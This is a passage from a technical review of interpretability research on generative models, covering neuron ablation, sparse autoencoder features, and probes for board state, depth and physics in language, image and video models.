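For diffusion models, the recent evidence on single neurons is less encouraging. Much of it comes from attempts to make a model forget a concept, such as an artist's style. *Selective Fine-Tuning for Targeted and Robust Concept Unlearning* (2026) reports a direct test on Stable Diffusion 1.5. Switching off the 23 neurons identified for "Van Gogh" removed the style but also worsened images for unrelated prompts such as "Realistic Man". With all 14 neurons identified for "Dog" switched off, the model still drew dogs.

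The Van Gogh neurons were not specific, probably because they also carried information about other concepts, whereas the dog neurons were not enough to account for the concept, much like the 20 chair units in the conference rooms. *Concept Acupuncturist* (2026) concludes more generally that locating a concept in neurons is too imprecise for removing it cleanly, and proposes using sparse autoencoder features instead. Its authors have an interest in that conclusion because they are presenting the alternative.

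Several differences could explain why objects were easier to remove from a GAN. A Progressive GAN generates one kind of scene and produces the image in a single pass. Stable Diffusion uses one network for a very wide range of subjects, so its neurons may have to serve more purposes. It also runs that network many times for each image, and cross-attention supplies the word "dog" from the prompt again at every step. The two examples in *Selective Fine-Tuning for Targeted and Robust Concept Unlearning* are not enough to separate these factors, since they involve small sets of neurons chosen in one way.

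The choice of neurons may matter as much in image models as it did in language models, where measuring neurons before one projection rather than after it made the sets 100 times smaller. Stable Diffusion 1.5 uses a U-Net, but diffusion transformers have MLP layers of the same general kind as Llama's, so Arora and colleagues' explanation should apply to them as well. If it does, an ablation before the projection would need far fewer units than one after it.

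## Features found by sparse autoencoders

Word vectors gave an early sign that networks can represent a property as a direction that no single unit captures. In 2013, Mikolov and colleagues reported that the vectors a trained network assigns to words appear to obey simple arithmetic:

V("king") − V("man") + V("woman") ≈ V("queen")

In word embeddings, the vector from "man" to "woman" is roughly the same as the vector from "king" to "queen", so one direction seems to represent gender across different words. In 2015, Radford and colleagues reported similar arithmetic on the random vectors that a GAN turns into pictures.

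Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, cite both results as grounds for describing activations as sums of features. If features 1, 2 and so on have directions W₁, W₂, ... and are present with strengths x₁, x₂, ..., the activation is

x₁W₁ + x₂W₂ + ...

A unit is then the special case in which a feature's direction runs along one axis. Whether to expect this alignment depends on the layer. Multiplying every word vector by an invertible matrix and building the inverse into the next layer's weights leaves the network's output unchanged but changes what each unit represents, so the original units can't have been special. The same holds for the residual stream, the vector that a transformer carries from layer to layer at each position. Inside an MLP, the nonlinear function makes the axes special, as Arora and colleagues argued for Llama.

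### Three features in two dimensions

An n-dimensional space can hold only n directions at right angles to each other, but the number of directions that are almost at right angles grows exponentially with n. In superposition, a network uses these almost perpendicular directions to represent more features than it has dimensions. This causes interference, in which reading off one feature also picks up a little of the others.

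The arithmetic is easy to follow with three features in a plane, 120 degrees apart:

W₁ = (1, 0), W₂ = (−1/2, √3/2), W₃ = (−1/2, −√3/2)

The simplest way to read a feature is to take the dot product of the activation with the feature's direction. The dot product of each direction with itself is 1, and with either of the others it is −1/2. The reading for feature 1 is therefore x₁ − x₂/2 − x₃/2, and the other two readings have the same form. Applying ReLU, a common nonlinear function that sets negative numbers to zero and leaves the rest unchanged, then removes part of the error.

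| True strengths | Readings | Readings after ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 0 | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| 1, 0.3, 0 | 0.85, −0.2, −0.65 | 0.85, 0, 0 |
| 1, 1, 0 | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| 1, 1, 1 | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

A feature present on its own is recovered perfectly. When two are present, both lose strength and the weaker one may vanish, and three equally strong features cancel out completely. How much this matters depends on how often features coincide. If each of the three is present 5 per cent of the time, independently of the others, two or more coincide in only about 5 per cent of the cases where any is present, compared with 57 per cent if each is present half the time.

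Elhage and colleagues trained tiny networks on artificial data to store five features of unequal importance in two dimensions, and found that the arrangement changed with sparsity. When features were usually present, the network gave the two most important ones a dimension each and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80 per cent of the time, the network stored four, in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90 per cent, it stored all five as a pentagon. They also found other arrangements, including triangles like the one above. They say it is very unclear how much of this generalises to real networks.

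### The encoder, the decoder and the loss

If a network does store features in superposition, looking at its units will not reveal them, and a researcher needs a way to recover the directions, which is the purpose of a sparse autoencoder. In its basic form, it takes an activation x and computes

h = ReLU(W_E x + b_E)

x̂ = W_D h + b_D

The encoder (first line) produces a list h of feature strengths, which is usually much longer than x. The decoder (second line) rebuilds the activation from them. Each column of the matrix W_D is the direction of one feature, and together the columns form the dictionary. Training minimises

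L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖h‖₁

where the left-hand term is the reconstruction error, ‖h‖₁ is the sum of the feature strengths and λ sets how heavily that sum counts. Many recent versions drop the penalty and simply keep the k largest entries of h, which is called TopK.

The triangle shows why the loss needs a penalty. Since W₁, W₂ and W₃ add up to zero, the strengths (1, 0.3, 0) and (1.5, 0.8, 0.5) produce the same activation, so both give the same reconstruction error. The penalty favours the first set, whose sum is 1.3 rather than 2.8. That set is the right answer only if features really are sparse, which is an assumption of the method that training an autoencoder cannot confirm.

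Researchers train the autoencoder without specifying which concepts it should find. A person or a language model names each feature afterwards, based on the inputs on which it is most active. To test a feature causally, researchers use steering, which adds a multiple of the feature's decoder direction to the network's activations while it runs.

### One dictionary for text and pictures

Researchers first applied the method widely to autoregressive language models. In 2024, a team at Anthropic trained autoencoders on text activations from Claude 3 Sonnet, a language model that also accepts images. The team nevertheless found features that respond to both text and images, and the best known of these is for the Golden Gate Bridge (Rajaram, Schwettmann and colleagues, *Line of Sight*, 2025).

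Rajaram and colleagues asked how far this sharing goes in LLaVA-NeXT, an open vision-language model with 7 billion parameters. Its developers had attached an image encoder to a language model trained on text, then trained the combination further. The researchers trained autoencoders with about 32,000 features at five middle layers, on a mix of image and text activations. For a sample of features, human raters separately described the images and the words that activated each feature. A feature counted as multimodal if the two descriptions matched. The shares of multimodal features and multimodal neurons both rose with depth.

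The model does not necessarily use a shared feature to interpret pictures. Rajaram and colleagues took the average activation over images of one class, such as pizza, subtracted the average for another class and added the difference at the image positions. This changed the model's descriptions as intended. With steering towards pizza, the model described a photograph of hay bales as a picnic scene, still outdoors. A direction built in the same way from the words for the two classes steered no better than a random vector. The researchers also zeroed all activations at the image positions, one layer at a time. This severely damaged the descriptions when done in early layers, but after layer 12 it had almost no effect on their coherence. Most of the information the model uses from the image positions has therefore been transferred elsewhere before the features there become strongly multimodal.

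The evidence for this model favours largely separate codes for text and images that converge late. This is one model, built by joining two separately trained networks, and Claude may differ. Directions for image classes fit the autoencoder's dictionary well, since steering with 20 features worked about as well as steering with the full direction. But raters found neurons nearly as interpretable as autoencoder features, so interpretability alone gives little reason to prefer the dictionary here.

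### Diffusion language models

Diffusion language models refine their output repeatedly, as most image generators do, so they are a useful test of whether a finding depends on the type of data or on the method of generation. *DLM-Scope* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) trained TopK autoencoders with about 16,000 features at six layers of two such models, Dream-7B and LLaDA-8B. For comparison, it trained matching autoencoders on two autoregressive models of similar size, Qwen-2.5-7B and LLaMA-3-8B. Because the diffusion models take partly masked text as input, it used separate autoencoders for masked and unmasked positions.

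The features look much like those of other language models. One responds to the letters "ht" wherever they occur, and another to mentions of the Internet of Things. To score such descriptions, Wang and colleagues had a language model predict from each one which unseen passages would activate the feature. Every prediction for "ht" was correct. The description "the letter 'e'" scored only 29 per cent, because the scoring model predicted that the feature would activate on all fourteen passages and it activated on four.

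Wang and colleagues replaced the activations at one layer with the autoencoder's reconstruction and let the model carry on. In the autoregressive models, this generally made predictions worse, as expected from a reconstruction that loses information. In the early layers of both diffusion models, the loss on masked words unexpectedly fell when the autoencoder used few features. Wang and colleagues do not establish why. Early activations in a partly masked text may contain variation that hampers prediction, and a very sparse code may discard it. In that case, an equally lossy compression without learned features, such as keeping only the directions of greatest variance, might help just as much. Until somebody makes that comparison, the lower loss is weak evidence that the features themselves are meaningful.

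Wang and colleagues also compared steering. Their score adds the gain in the intended concept to 0.3 times the relative change in fluency, which is often negative. The table shows the results for Qwen and for the better of the two kinds of Dream autoencoder at each layer.

| Layer | Qwen-2.5-7B | Dream-7B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.04 | 0.11 |
| 5 | 0.08 | 0.12 |
| 10 | 0.08 | 0.13 |
| 14 | 0.14 | 0.11 |
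| 23 | 0.15 | 0.24 |
| 27 | −0.02 | 0.38 |

Dream is ahead of Qwen at every layer but one, and its lead is largest at the deepest layer. This may be due to how Dream generates text rather than to better features. The researchers added the direction at every position in each of 30 denoising steps, and Dream can update its predictions for the whole passage at each step, whereas Qwen has to fix each word before generating the next.

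Wang and colleagues then used the features to study the order in which Dream fills in words. On 800 school mathematics problems, the model answered 8 per cent correctly when it filled positions in random order. When it filled the positions where it was most certain first, it answered 56 or 59 per cent correctly, depending on the measure of certainty. In these two successful orders, the features at still-masked positions changed a lot early on and then settled. Features in deep layers also kept changing after a word was fixed, more than they did under the random order. This is a correlation across only three orders, so it is unclear whether the changing features help the model solve the problems.

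### Image generators

Surkov and colleagues applied sparse autoencoders to image generation by training them on several layers of the U-Net in SDXL Turbo, a fast version of Stable Diffusion XL. Shabalin, Kharlapenko and colleagues (2025) report in *Interpreting Large Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Dictionary Learning* that Surkov's group steered images with individual features and also generated images from features alone.

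Shabalin and colleagues applied a similar approach to FLUX.1, a diffusion transformer with 12 billion parameters, using a variant that can generate an image in one step. The recipe from language models initially left more than 99 per cent of the features dead, meaning almost never active, although the autoencoder still explained over 60 per cent of the variance in the activations. This happened because most of the variance lay in a few dozen directions, far more concentrated than the researchers would expect in a text model, so an autoencoder could achieve a low error by representing only those directions. Rescaling the activations so that every direction had equal variance reduced the dead features to under 30 per cent.

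The automatic method for naming and scoring features was adapted from language models. One run of a vision-language model was given images with the active regions painted blue and generated a description, and another classified new images by whether they fitted it. Autoencoder features generally scored higher than the network's MLP neurons, although a few neurons scored exceptionally well. These neurons were active over connected areas of the image with a constant meaning, much like the table and sofa units in GANs. The comparison measures how easy the features are to describe, not whether a small set of neurons could account for the network's behaviour, as Arora and colleagues found in Llama.

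The score also doesn't capture some differences that people can easily see. Shabalin and colleagues tried another kind of dictionary, whose entries are activations picked from the data instead of learned directions. It scored about as well as the autoencoder, but its features mostly stood for colours, textures and regions, while the autoencoder's stood for more concrete things such as hats and faces.

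Steering had limits. A feature for anime style changed the picture for the prompt "A cartoon" but not for one like "A person". Subtracting a feature sometimes removed small details, but only with much more elaborate prompts, and steering at every step left visible artifacts. Shabalin and colleagues suggest that a feature in a later layer has little effect unless earlier layers have already produced a related image. Similarly, the door units in the church GAN produced doors on buildings but not in the sky. Since the two architectures are very different, dependence on context may be a general property of image generators, in which case a feature's direction is only part of the mechanism.

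Some researchers train the dictionary on the text encoder instead. In *Supervised sparse auto-encoders for interpretable and compositional representations*, El Harzli, Wallner and colleagues (2026) fixed in advance which entries stood for which concept, and fitted the rest to about 1,500 encoded prompts for Stable Diffusion 3.5. Swapping the entries for brown and blond hair changed the hair as intended in all of the 50-plus images they inspected, including combinations absent from the training prompts. This is evidence about the encoder, not the image network. In *Uncovering Conceptual Blindspots in Generative Image Models Using Sparse Autoencoders*, Bohacek, Fel and colleagues (2025) also don't examine the generator's internals. They use a dictionary that describes finished images to find things that generators draw too rarely, such as bird feeders.

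### Features that last through denoising

In a diffusion model, a feature can appear at one denoising step, persist and later fade. To handle this, Tinaz and colleagues trained a separate autoencoder for each time step and matched the features afterwards. Surkov and colleagues reused a dictionary from a single step. TIDE shares one dictionary across all steps but also gives its encoder the time step as an input. In *Residualized Temporal Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Diffusion Models* (2026), Yeung, Poduval and colleagues wanted each feature to cover the whole denoising process and show when it is active.

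They recorded one layer of Stable Diffusion 1.5 at six points of a 50-step generation. An obvious approach would be to join the six activations into one long vector and train an autoencoder on that. But neighbouring steps are very similar: a linear prediction from one recorded step to the next explains about two thirds of the variance. An autoencoder trained on the joined vector would spend most of its features on content that is merely carried forward. Yeung and colleagues therefore kept the activation a₀ at the start and replaced each later one by its residual, the part that the prediction misses:

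rᵢ = aᵢ − (Wᵢaᵢ₋₁ + bᵢ)

Suppose content appears at the third recorded step and then stays unchanged. In the raw activations, its strength over time is 0, 0, 1, 1, 1, 1. If the linear prediction carries it forward correctly, its strength in the residuals is 0, 0, 1, 0, 0, 0, so a feature that describes it needs to cover only one step. Applying the predictions again recovers the feature's strength at all six steps.

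With this change, 64 per cent of the 3,840 features had at least three fifths of their effect in one transition between recorded steps, compared with 4 per cent for an autoencoder trained on the raw activations. As expected, the new method explained less of the variance in the raw activations (47 per cent against 58) and more of the variance in the residuals (31 per cent against 18).

To check whether the timing was real, Yeung and colleagues changed the prompt partway through, for example from a cat to a tiger. They did this for 290 pairs of prompts at four points. Without training a classifier, they used the time courses of the five features that changed most to identify when the switch happened. They were right in 60 per cent of cases, compared with 25 per cent, which is chance, for the autoencoder trained on raw activations.

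In a related test where a classifier could use all the features, a separate dictionary for each step scored 63 per cent, against 45 per cent for the new method, because each of its features exists at only one step and so reveals which step it is. But separate dictionaries can't follow a feature from one step to the next. The new method also outperformed a shared dictionary on DiT-XL/2, a diffusion transformer that generates an image of an object of a given class. A classifier restricted to five features was 62 per cent accurate at identifying when the class label changed, compared with 54 per cent for a TIDE-style dictionary and 33 per cent by chance.

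These tests locate a change, but Yeung and colleagues report that the five features do not indicate what kind of edit was made. They also leave the features' causal role open. The method is good for studying when something enters an image, including whether there are critical windows, but it has so far been applied to only one layer in each of two models.

### What a good reconstruction can hide

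Autoencoders trained on image models other than FLUX.1 have also had dead features. In *D-Scope*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained 150 autoencoders on two diffusion transformers that generate images in one step, SANA-Sprint and Nitro-1-PixArt. They varied the layer, the type of autoencoder and the preparation of the data. In their most extreme example, the autoencoder explained 99.97 per cent of the variance with only 1.5 per cent of its features in use. Xu and colleagues tried to interpret a feature only if it was active on at least 64 different images, and just 0.5 per cent of a sample of this autoencoder's features met that requirement.

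Subtracting the average activation before training generally brought more features into use, and for two of the three types of autoencoder it increased the number that met this requirement by a factor of 1.8 to 4.4. The network was the same each time, so the number of features in a dictionary is a poor measure of how many concepts a network has. Kissane and colleagues, cited by Rajaram and colleagues, found that the features in a language model's dictionary also depend heavily on the texts used to train the dictionary, so a concept missing from it may still be present in the network.

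A feature can look meaningful but reflect little that the network learned, like many that Heap and colleagues found in randomly initialized transformers. Shabalin and colleagues acknowledge that their scores for FLUX.1 might also be high for features that only track simple properties of the image, such as colour. For language models, the best evidence that features reflect learning comes from *SAEBench*, where measures based on labelled concepts distinguished a trained network from a random one. For image generators, the steering results are better evidence than the feature descriptions, because a random network produces no coherent picture to steer.

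### Steering compared with simpler methods

Sparse autoencoders may not be the best tool even for steering language models. In 2025, Wu and colleagues tested steering methods on a benchmark called AxBench and concluded that even simple baselines outperform sparse autoencoders. Arad and colleagues replied the same year that autoencoders steer well if one selects the right features. As Xu and colleagues summarise the argument, a feature that is active when a concept occurs does not necessarily produce that concept in the output. Selecting features by their activity alone can therefore make an autoencoder seem worse at steering than it is.

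The steering experiments in *D-Scope* are relevant to both positions. Xu and colleagues tried to change one property of an object with a single feature, for example to make a table wooden. To choose the feature, they used SigLIP 2, a model that places images and text in a common space. They represented each feature in that space by the average of the image patches that activated it most, and picked the one closest to the requested text. Then they added the feature's direction inside the object's outline at every step, and measured how much closer the object moved to the text.

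A plain search for "red dress" can return a feature for dresses. Subtracting the vector for "dress" from the one for "red dress" before searching, as in word-vector arithmetic, emphasises the colour. This raised the average gain by 40 per cent on SANA-Sprint and by 11 per cent on Nitro-1-PixArt. Both searches used the same dictionaries, so the improvement comes entirely from feature selection, which supports Arad and colleagues.

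The simpler method still worked better. Xu and colleagues generated a second image from a prompt that included the desired property, and used the difference between the two images' activations as the direction. The best dictionary achieved 86 per cent of this direction's gain on SANA-Sprint and 78 per cent on Nitro-1-PixArt, while the average dictionary achieved 79 and 69 per cent. On SANA-Sprint, the best single feature also changed the rest of the picture slightly more than this direction did. The comparison is demanding for the dictionaries because the activation difference requires an example of the finished edit, while the feature requires only a few words.

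Two choices in the experiment probably make the features look more effective than they are. SigLIP 2 both selects the feature and scores the result, so a feature may score well because of image properties that affect only SigLIP 2's scores. Xu and colleagues also used the same score to choose the best strength separately for each image. That raises the result for any direction, and testing a random direction in the same way would measure by how much. Even so, the images support the modest claim that one direction from an unlabelled dictionary can often change a chosen property of a chosen object. It is less clear whether the generator relies on that direction when it draws a red dress without the intervention.

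## Decoding scene depth and board positions from activations

A sparse autoencoder produces features first, and a researcher then has to work out what they stand for. Probing starts from a known property, such as how far each part of a scene is from the camera. The researcher runs the network on many inputs, records the activations x at one layer, and trains a small classifier or regressor to predict the property from them, while the network's own weights stay fixed. For a property with three possible values, a linear probe computes

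p = softmax(Wx)

Training adjusts only the matrix W, which holds one direction in activation space for each value. A nonlinear probe adds a hidden layer and computes softmax(W₁ ReLU(W₂x)).

A good score may only mean that the information is present in the activations, as it must be for any visible property of the output. A powerful probe could also compute the property itself. A linear probe is less able to do this, but *Probing Physics in Motion Diffusion Models Against Their Own Estimate* (2026) points out that it still measures what a fixed readout can decode, not what the model uses. Probing an untrained model as a control gives an estimate of how much of the score comes from the input and the architecture. Intervening on the activations tests whether the model uses the property. Amnesic probing removes the property from the activations and measures the change in behaviour. The studies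 below more often edit the activations until the probe gives a different reading, then check whether the output changes to match.

### A board position behind a list of moves

In the board game Othello, two players take turns placing discs on an eight-by-eight board. Each new disc must trap some of the opponent's discs in a line, and the trapped discs change colour. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained an eight-layer transformer, Othello-GPT, to predict the next move from the moves so far. Each move was one of 60 tokens, such as "E3". The model trained on 20 million games of random legal moves and was given neither the rules nor a picture of the board.

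The model's top prediction was an illegal move in 0.01 per cent of cases, compared with 93.29 per cent for an untrained copy. Memorised games can't explain this low error rate. Li and colleagues trained another copy without any games that opened with C5, one of the four possible first moves, and its error rate on the full test set was just 0.02 per cent.

A move list shows directly which tiles are occupied, but a disc can change colour many times. Li and colleagues therefore trained probes to classify each tile as black, white or empty. Linear probes misclassified at least 20.4 per cent of tiles, not much better than the 26.7 per cent on an untrained network. A nonlinear probe misclassified only 1.7 per cent at the seventh layer, compared with 26.2 per cent on the untrained network. Li and colleagues concluded that the model represents the board nonlinearly.

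Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) showed in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* that the linear probes had failed because of their labels. The network encodes each disc as belonging to the current player or to the opponent, not as black or white. If the activation along some direction is +1 for the current player's discs and −1 for the opponent's, a black disc that stays in place gives +1 on one turn and −1 on the next, so this direction can't identify black discs on every turn. A nonlinear probe can identify them by combining the activation with information about whose turn it is. Linear probes trained with the labels "mine", "yours" and "empty" reached 99.6 per cent accuracy. A poor probe score is therefore weak evidence that a property is missing, since the network may encode a closely related property instead.

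To find out whether the model uses the board, Li and colleagues changed the colour of one tile in the activations. They repeatedly adjusted the activations by

x′ = x − α ∂L/∂x

where L measures how far the probe's reading is from the desired board and α is the step size. They repeated the edit at each layer from the fourth onwards, because later layers also draw on unedited activations and partly undo the change. If the altered board had N legal moves, they compared these with the model's N most probable moves and counted every illegal move included and every legal move missed. The average was 0.12 errors, compared with 2.68 without the edit. On boards that no legal game can reach, it was 0.06 compared with 2.59. These unreachable boards are the best evidence, because the model can't have seen any game that leads to one.

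Nanda and colleagues used linear directions, so they could edit the board just by adding a vector at each layer. Errors averaged 0.10 when they changed a disc's colour and 0.02 when they erased a disc. They also found that the board does not fully explain the model's predictions, since from about the middle of the game, the correct legal moves could often be read from an earlier layer than the complete board. Nearly every empty tile is legal late in the game, so a simpler computation may be enough at that stage. Editing the board still worked in end games, with an average of 0.112 errors, which suggests that several circuits contribute at once.

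### Depth and foreground objects in Stable Diffusion

Viégas and Wattenberg, who had worked on the Othello study, then used much the same design on an image generator. In *Beyond Surface Statistics*, Chen, Viégas and Wattenberg (2023) probed Stable Diffusion 1.4, which was trained without depth maps. They generated 1,000 images in 15 denoising steps each and kept 617, using 246 to train the probes and 371 to test them. They discarded offensive or corrupted images, flat ones such as comic art, and those without a clear foreground object, so the scores apply to pictures in which depth and foreground are fairly easy to make out.

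Othello's rules give the exact state of every tile, but generated images come with no true depth labels, so Chen and colleagues used two other networks to label the finished images. MiDaS estimated relative depth, and TRACER outlined the most prominent object. The probes were then trained to predict these labels from the generator's self-attention layers, which move information between image locations.

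The Dice coefficient measured how closely the region marked by the probe matched the object. It is twice the area the two regions share, divided by the sum of their areas. If the probe marks 400 pixels, the object covers 500 and they share 300, the coefficient is 600 / 900 = 0.67. At the last step, probes on the decoder's layers had an average coefficient of 0.85, while the best result on an untrained copy was 0.30. The average depth error was 0.47, compared with 0.95 for the best untrained result.

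The probes could outline the main object as early as step 2, when the decoded picture still looked like noise, and they recovered the layout of a hotel room by step 5. MiDaS failed on the partly denoised pictures of the same room until step 11. This comparison favours the probes because they were trained on activations from noisy steps, while MiDaS was not trained on such pictures. Chen and colleagues also probed Stable Diffusion's image compressor in the same way, which gives a fairer comparison. At step 5, the compressor's activations gave a Dice coefficient of 0.15 for the main object, compared with 0.84 for the denoising network's. The denoising network had therefore made the layout much easier to decode than it was in the network's input.

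Next, Chen and colleagues tried to move the object:

1. They shifted the object's outline by 90 to 120 pixels both horizontally and vertically, in an image 512 pixels wide.
2. They kept the prompt and the starting noise the same, and adjusted the activations of the decoder's self-attention layers until the probe's reading matched the shifted outline.
3. They did this during the first five steps and let the generator finish the picture normally.
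4. They ran TRACER on the new picture and compared its outline with the shifted one.

Over 1,855 trials, the median Dice coefficient was 0.69, compared with a baseline of 0.46 for the overlap between the original outline and the shifted one. Shifting the depth map in a similar way reduced the median error from 1.02 to 0.63. In a few other examples, Chen and colleagues copied an object within the depth representation, and a second object appeared in the picture. When they increased the copy's depth, the second object appeared further away.

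| | Othello board | Main object in image | Depth in image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measure for the probe | Tiles wrong | Dice coefficient (higher is better) | Error (lower is better) |
| Trained network | 1.7% | 0.85 | 0.47 |
| Untrained network | 26.2% | 0.30 | 0.95 |
| Measure for the intervention | Wrong moves | Dice coefficient | Error |
| With intervention | 0.12 | 0.69 | 0.63 |
| Without intervention | 2.68 | 0.46 | 1.02 |

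The interventions removed about 96 per cent of the errors in Othello but only about 38 per cent of the depth error. Some of this gap probably comes from the labels, since MiDaS and TRACER make mistakes. An image generator also has to fit a moved object into a plausible scene, while a legal move depends only on the board. In both cases the output changed as the edit specified, which a direction that merely correlated with depth or board state would not explain.

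### The order of abstraction across layers

In *Semantic Hierarchy Emerges in Deep Generative Representations for Scene Synthesis*, Yang, Shen and Zhou (2019) worked out which layers of a GAN control which kinds of property. They studied StyleGAN, which feeds its random code into every layer rather than only the first. They generated 500,000 images and scored them with existing classifiers for properties such as indoor lighting. For each property, they trained a linear classifier to separate the codes of the 2,000 highest-scoring images from those of the 2,000 lowest. The property should change fastest along the direction n, which is perpendicular to the classifier's boundary.

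They then moved codes along this direction and measured the average of

max(F(G(z + λn)) − F(G(z)), 0)

where G generates the image, F scores the property and λ is the size of the step. Decreases count as zero, so even a random direction would score a little above zero, and only comparisons between layers or properties are informative. For the layer comparison, they made the change at one group of layers at a time. They also asked 20 people which group was best for changing each property. In the table, layers count from 0, and the grid sizes follow from StyleGAN's design, which has two layers at each resolution.

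| Layers | Grid | Property controlled | Choices for these layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–1 | 4 × 4 | Room layout and viewpoint | 95% |
| 2–5 | 8 × 8 to 16 × 16 | Kinds of object | 90% |
| 6–11 | 32 × 32 to 128 × 128 | Attributes such as lighting | 85% |
| 12–13 | 256 × 256 | Colour scheme | 75% |

The grid sizes explain much of this order. A layer with 16 locations can hardly control fine texture, and a change in the last two layers comes too late to rearrange the room, but training determined what the middle layers do. When Yang and colleagues changed a living room into a bedroom through the object layers, sofas tended to become beds or pillows, while ceilings and floors mostly stayed as they were. Bau and colleagues likewise found object units in the middle layers of another GAN.

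Language models start from words, so the order at the input end is reversed. In Othello-GPT, a probe can tell empty from occupied tiles with 98.9 per cent accuracy straight after the first attention heads. Nanda and colleagues could decode the newly flipped discs by about layer 3 and the colours of the whole board by about layer 4. *How GPT learns layer by layer* (2025) reports that early layers detect board patterns and deeper ones track changes during play. For natural language, Tenney and colleagues reported in 2019 that BERT, which reads text but doesn't generate it, handles parts of speech in earlier layers and relations between distant phrases in later ones. A generator must eventually turn such abstract information back into a single token, which may be why the error of Li and colleagues' nonlinear probe rose from 1.7 to 4.6 per cent at Othello-GPT's last layer.

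A GAN's layers go from overall layout to surface detail, whereas a language model's go from surface text to something more abstract and back. A diffusion network takes a picture as input and produces one as output, so one would expect a single pass to resemble a language model's. Its denoising steps are more like the GAN's layers, since layout becomes fixed early. The comparison is rough, because Schaerf found that diffusion models in the same family place layout in different layers.

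### Whether a readable board is a world model

Critics of the Othello results accept that the board can be decoded from the network's activations but question what that implies. Reverse-engineering work in 2024 found evidence that Othello-GPT computes the board using many independent rules, each covering a small part of it, rather than one compact procedure. On this view, the network has a collection of heuristics that happens to give the right answer on most boards.

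One reply, in the discussion of *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics*, is that such rules may be close to the best this architecture can do. A program would replay the game move by move, but a transformer with eight layers can't carry out up to 60 updates in sequence, so it has to handle many moves in parallel. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) summarises earlier work as showing that the model updates the board and then predicts legal moves from it, and local rules could carry out both steps.

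Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) make a different objection in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*. If several possible descriptions of the state are readable from the activations, an ordinary probe cannot determine which one the model relies on. They propose to test how a model generalises when it learns a new task from little data. For Othello, they give every board position a random label, 0 or 1, fine-tune the model on a few examples, and look at its predictions for other move lists. Over many such sets of labels, they measure

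R = P(same prediction | same board)

D = P(different predictions | different boards)

A model that relies on the board should give the same prediction for two move lists that lead to the same position, so its R should be high. D is also needed because a model that always predicts 0 has a perfect R.

Vafa and colleagues found that the models generalised only weakly by board and more by the set of legal next moves, so they tended to treat two different boards alike if both allowed the same moves. The researchers also trained a transformer on simulated planetary orbits, and it predicted orbits accurately even for new solar systems. After fine-tuning to predict gravitational force, it produced poor force vectors. The formulas that best described its force predictions did not resemble Newton's law and differed from one sample of solar systems to another.

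In reply to doubts about the Othello work, *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (Yuan and Søgaard, 2025) trained seven language models on the game, including LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5. It reports that all seven learned the layout of the board, with up to 99 per cent accuracy in a test without labels, and that the board features were very similar across models. This makes it unlikely that the original result was a quirk of one network. It doesn't answer Vafa and colleagues, who question whether the model relies on its representation of the board.

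The interventions are a better answer, because they show that Othello-GPT does use the board to predict moves. Vafa and colleagues tested how a model adapts to a new task, so both results can be true. Training rewarded the model for tracking the board only insofar as this helped it find legal moves, and fine-tuning may build mainly on the late layers, where the legal moves are easiest to read. Fine-tuning from a middle layer would test this explanation.

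Networks can learn more than local rules. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues) reports that the chess engine Leela represents future moves and relies on them in certain positions. But Leela learned to win games rather than to continue game transcripts, so this is only indirect evidence about generative networks.

Kamb and Ganguli's patch mosaics raise a similar doubt about images, since a network can produce new pictures from local matches alone. Chen and colleagues' results suggest that Stable Diffusion does more than match locally, because depth was harder to read from its convolutional layers than from its attention layers, which have access to the whole picture.

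### Motion and gravity in video generators

Video is a harder test, because speed and gravity can't be seen in any single frame. In an early test, *Geometry Forcing* (2025) trained a readout for depth on a video diffusion model that had learned from raw video, and found no meaningful geometry in the model's features. There was an incentive to find this gap, because the paper proposes a training method to fill it, and the paper examined only one model. Two larger studies from 2026 had more success, though they probed mainly for motion.

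*The Invisible Hand of Physics* (Esmati, Nath and colleagues, 2026) used videos of possible and impossible events, such as an object vanishing. The researchers ran each video backwards through the generation process, from clean video to noise, and probed the activations along the way. Probes on the smallest model, WAN-1.3B, distinguished possible from impossible videos with an average accuracy of 81.27 per cent. V-JEPA 2, the best of the comparison models that learned by prediction, reached 71.36 per cent. Probes on the generator's compressed video input performed at chance.

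Esmati and colleagues also added noise to one block of layers at a time during generation and measured how much less plausible the resulting video became. Noise did the most harm in different blocks from those where plausibility was easiest to read. In WAN-1.3B, plausibility was easiest to read from block 22 of 30, but noise had the largest effect in blocks 3 to 5. Probe scores are therefore a poor guide to which blocks most influence the output. They measured the harm with a plausibility probe, so this causal evidence is not independent of the probing.

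In *Does Physics Live in the Activations?*, Kneifl, Skalski and colleagues (2026) probed three video diffusion transformers using simulated scenes, for which the exact physical quantities are known. They rendered 200 videos each of rolling balls, collisions and thrown objects, and added noise. A probe for gravity explained 7 to 12 per cent of the variance from a single frame of the clean compressed video, but 41 to 81 per cent from the activations for a single frame. Most of the information was at the object itself, and probes restricted to the 1 or 2 per cent of positions around it did better than probes on the whole frame.

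Kneifl and colleagues say that the transformers construct this information, but it must already be in the input in some form, because the activations depend on nothing else. The network gathers it from several frames and makes it linearly readable. Shuffling the labels reduced the probes' performance to chance, which rules out an accidental fit. Measuring how much of this information attention gathers without training would require testing a transformer with random weights.

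The researchers also tested the probes on new scenes, for example with a can in place of the ball or a different camera angle. After they readjusted only the scale and offset of each probe, the median share of variance explained was 88 per cent for Wan 2.1 and 91 per cent for CogVideoX-1.5, down from 98 per cent for both in the original scenes. For Open-Sora 2.0 it fell from 84 to 30 per cent. Open-Sora's probes had therefore learned directions largely specific to the original scenes, which a test on those scenes alone would not have shown.

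Kneifl and colleagues then tried to reverse the direction of a rolling ball. They started with noise that produced a ball rolling left, and pushed the activations towards the probe's direction for "right" during the early, noisy steps. In all three models, this made the ball roll right more often than prompting for it did. The prompt worked in 30 per cent of cases for Wan and in at most 4 per cent for the other two. Pushing towards "left" never made the ball roll right. Attempts to steer other quantities failed, so the evidence shows that speed and gravity can be read from the activations, but not that the generator uses them.

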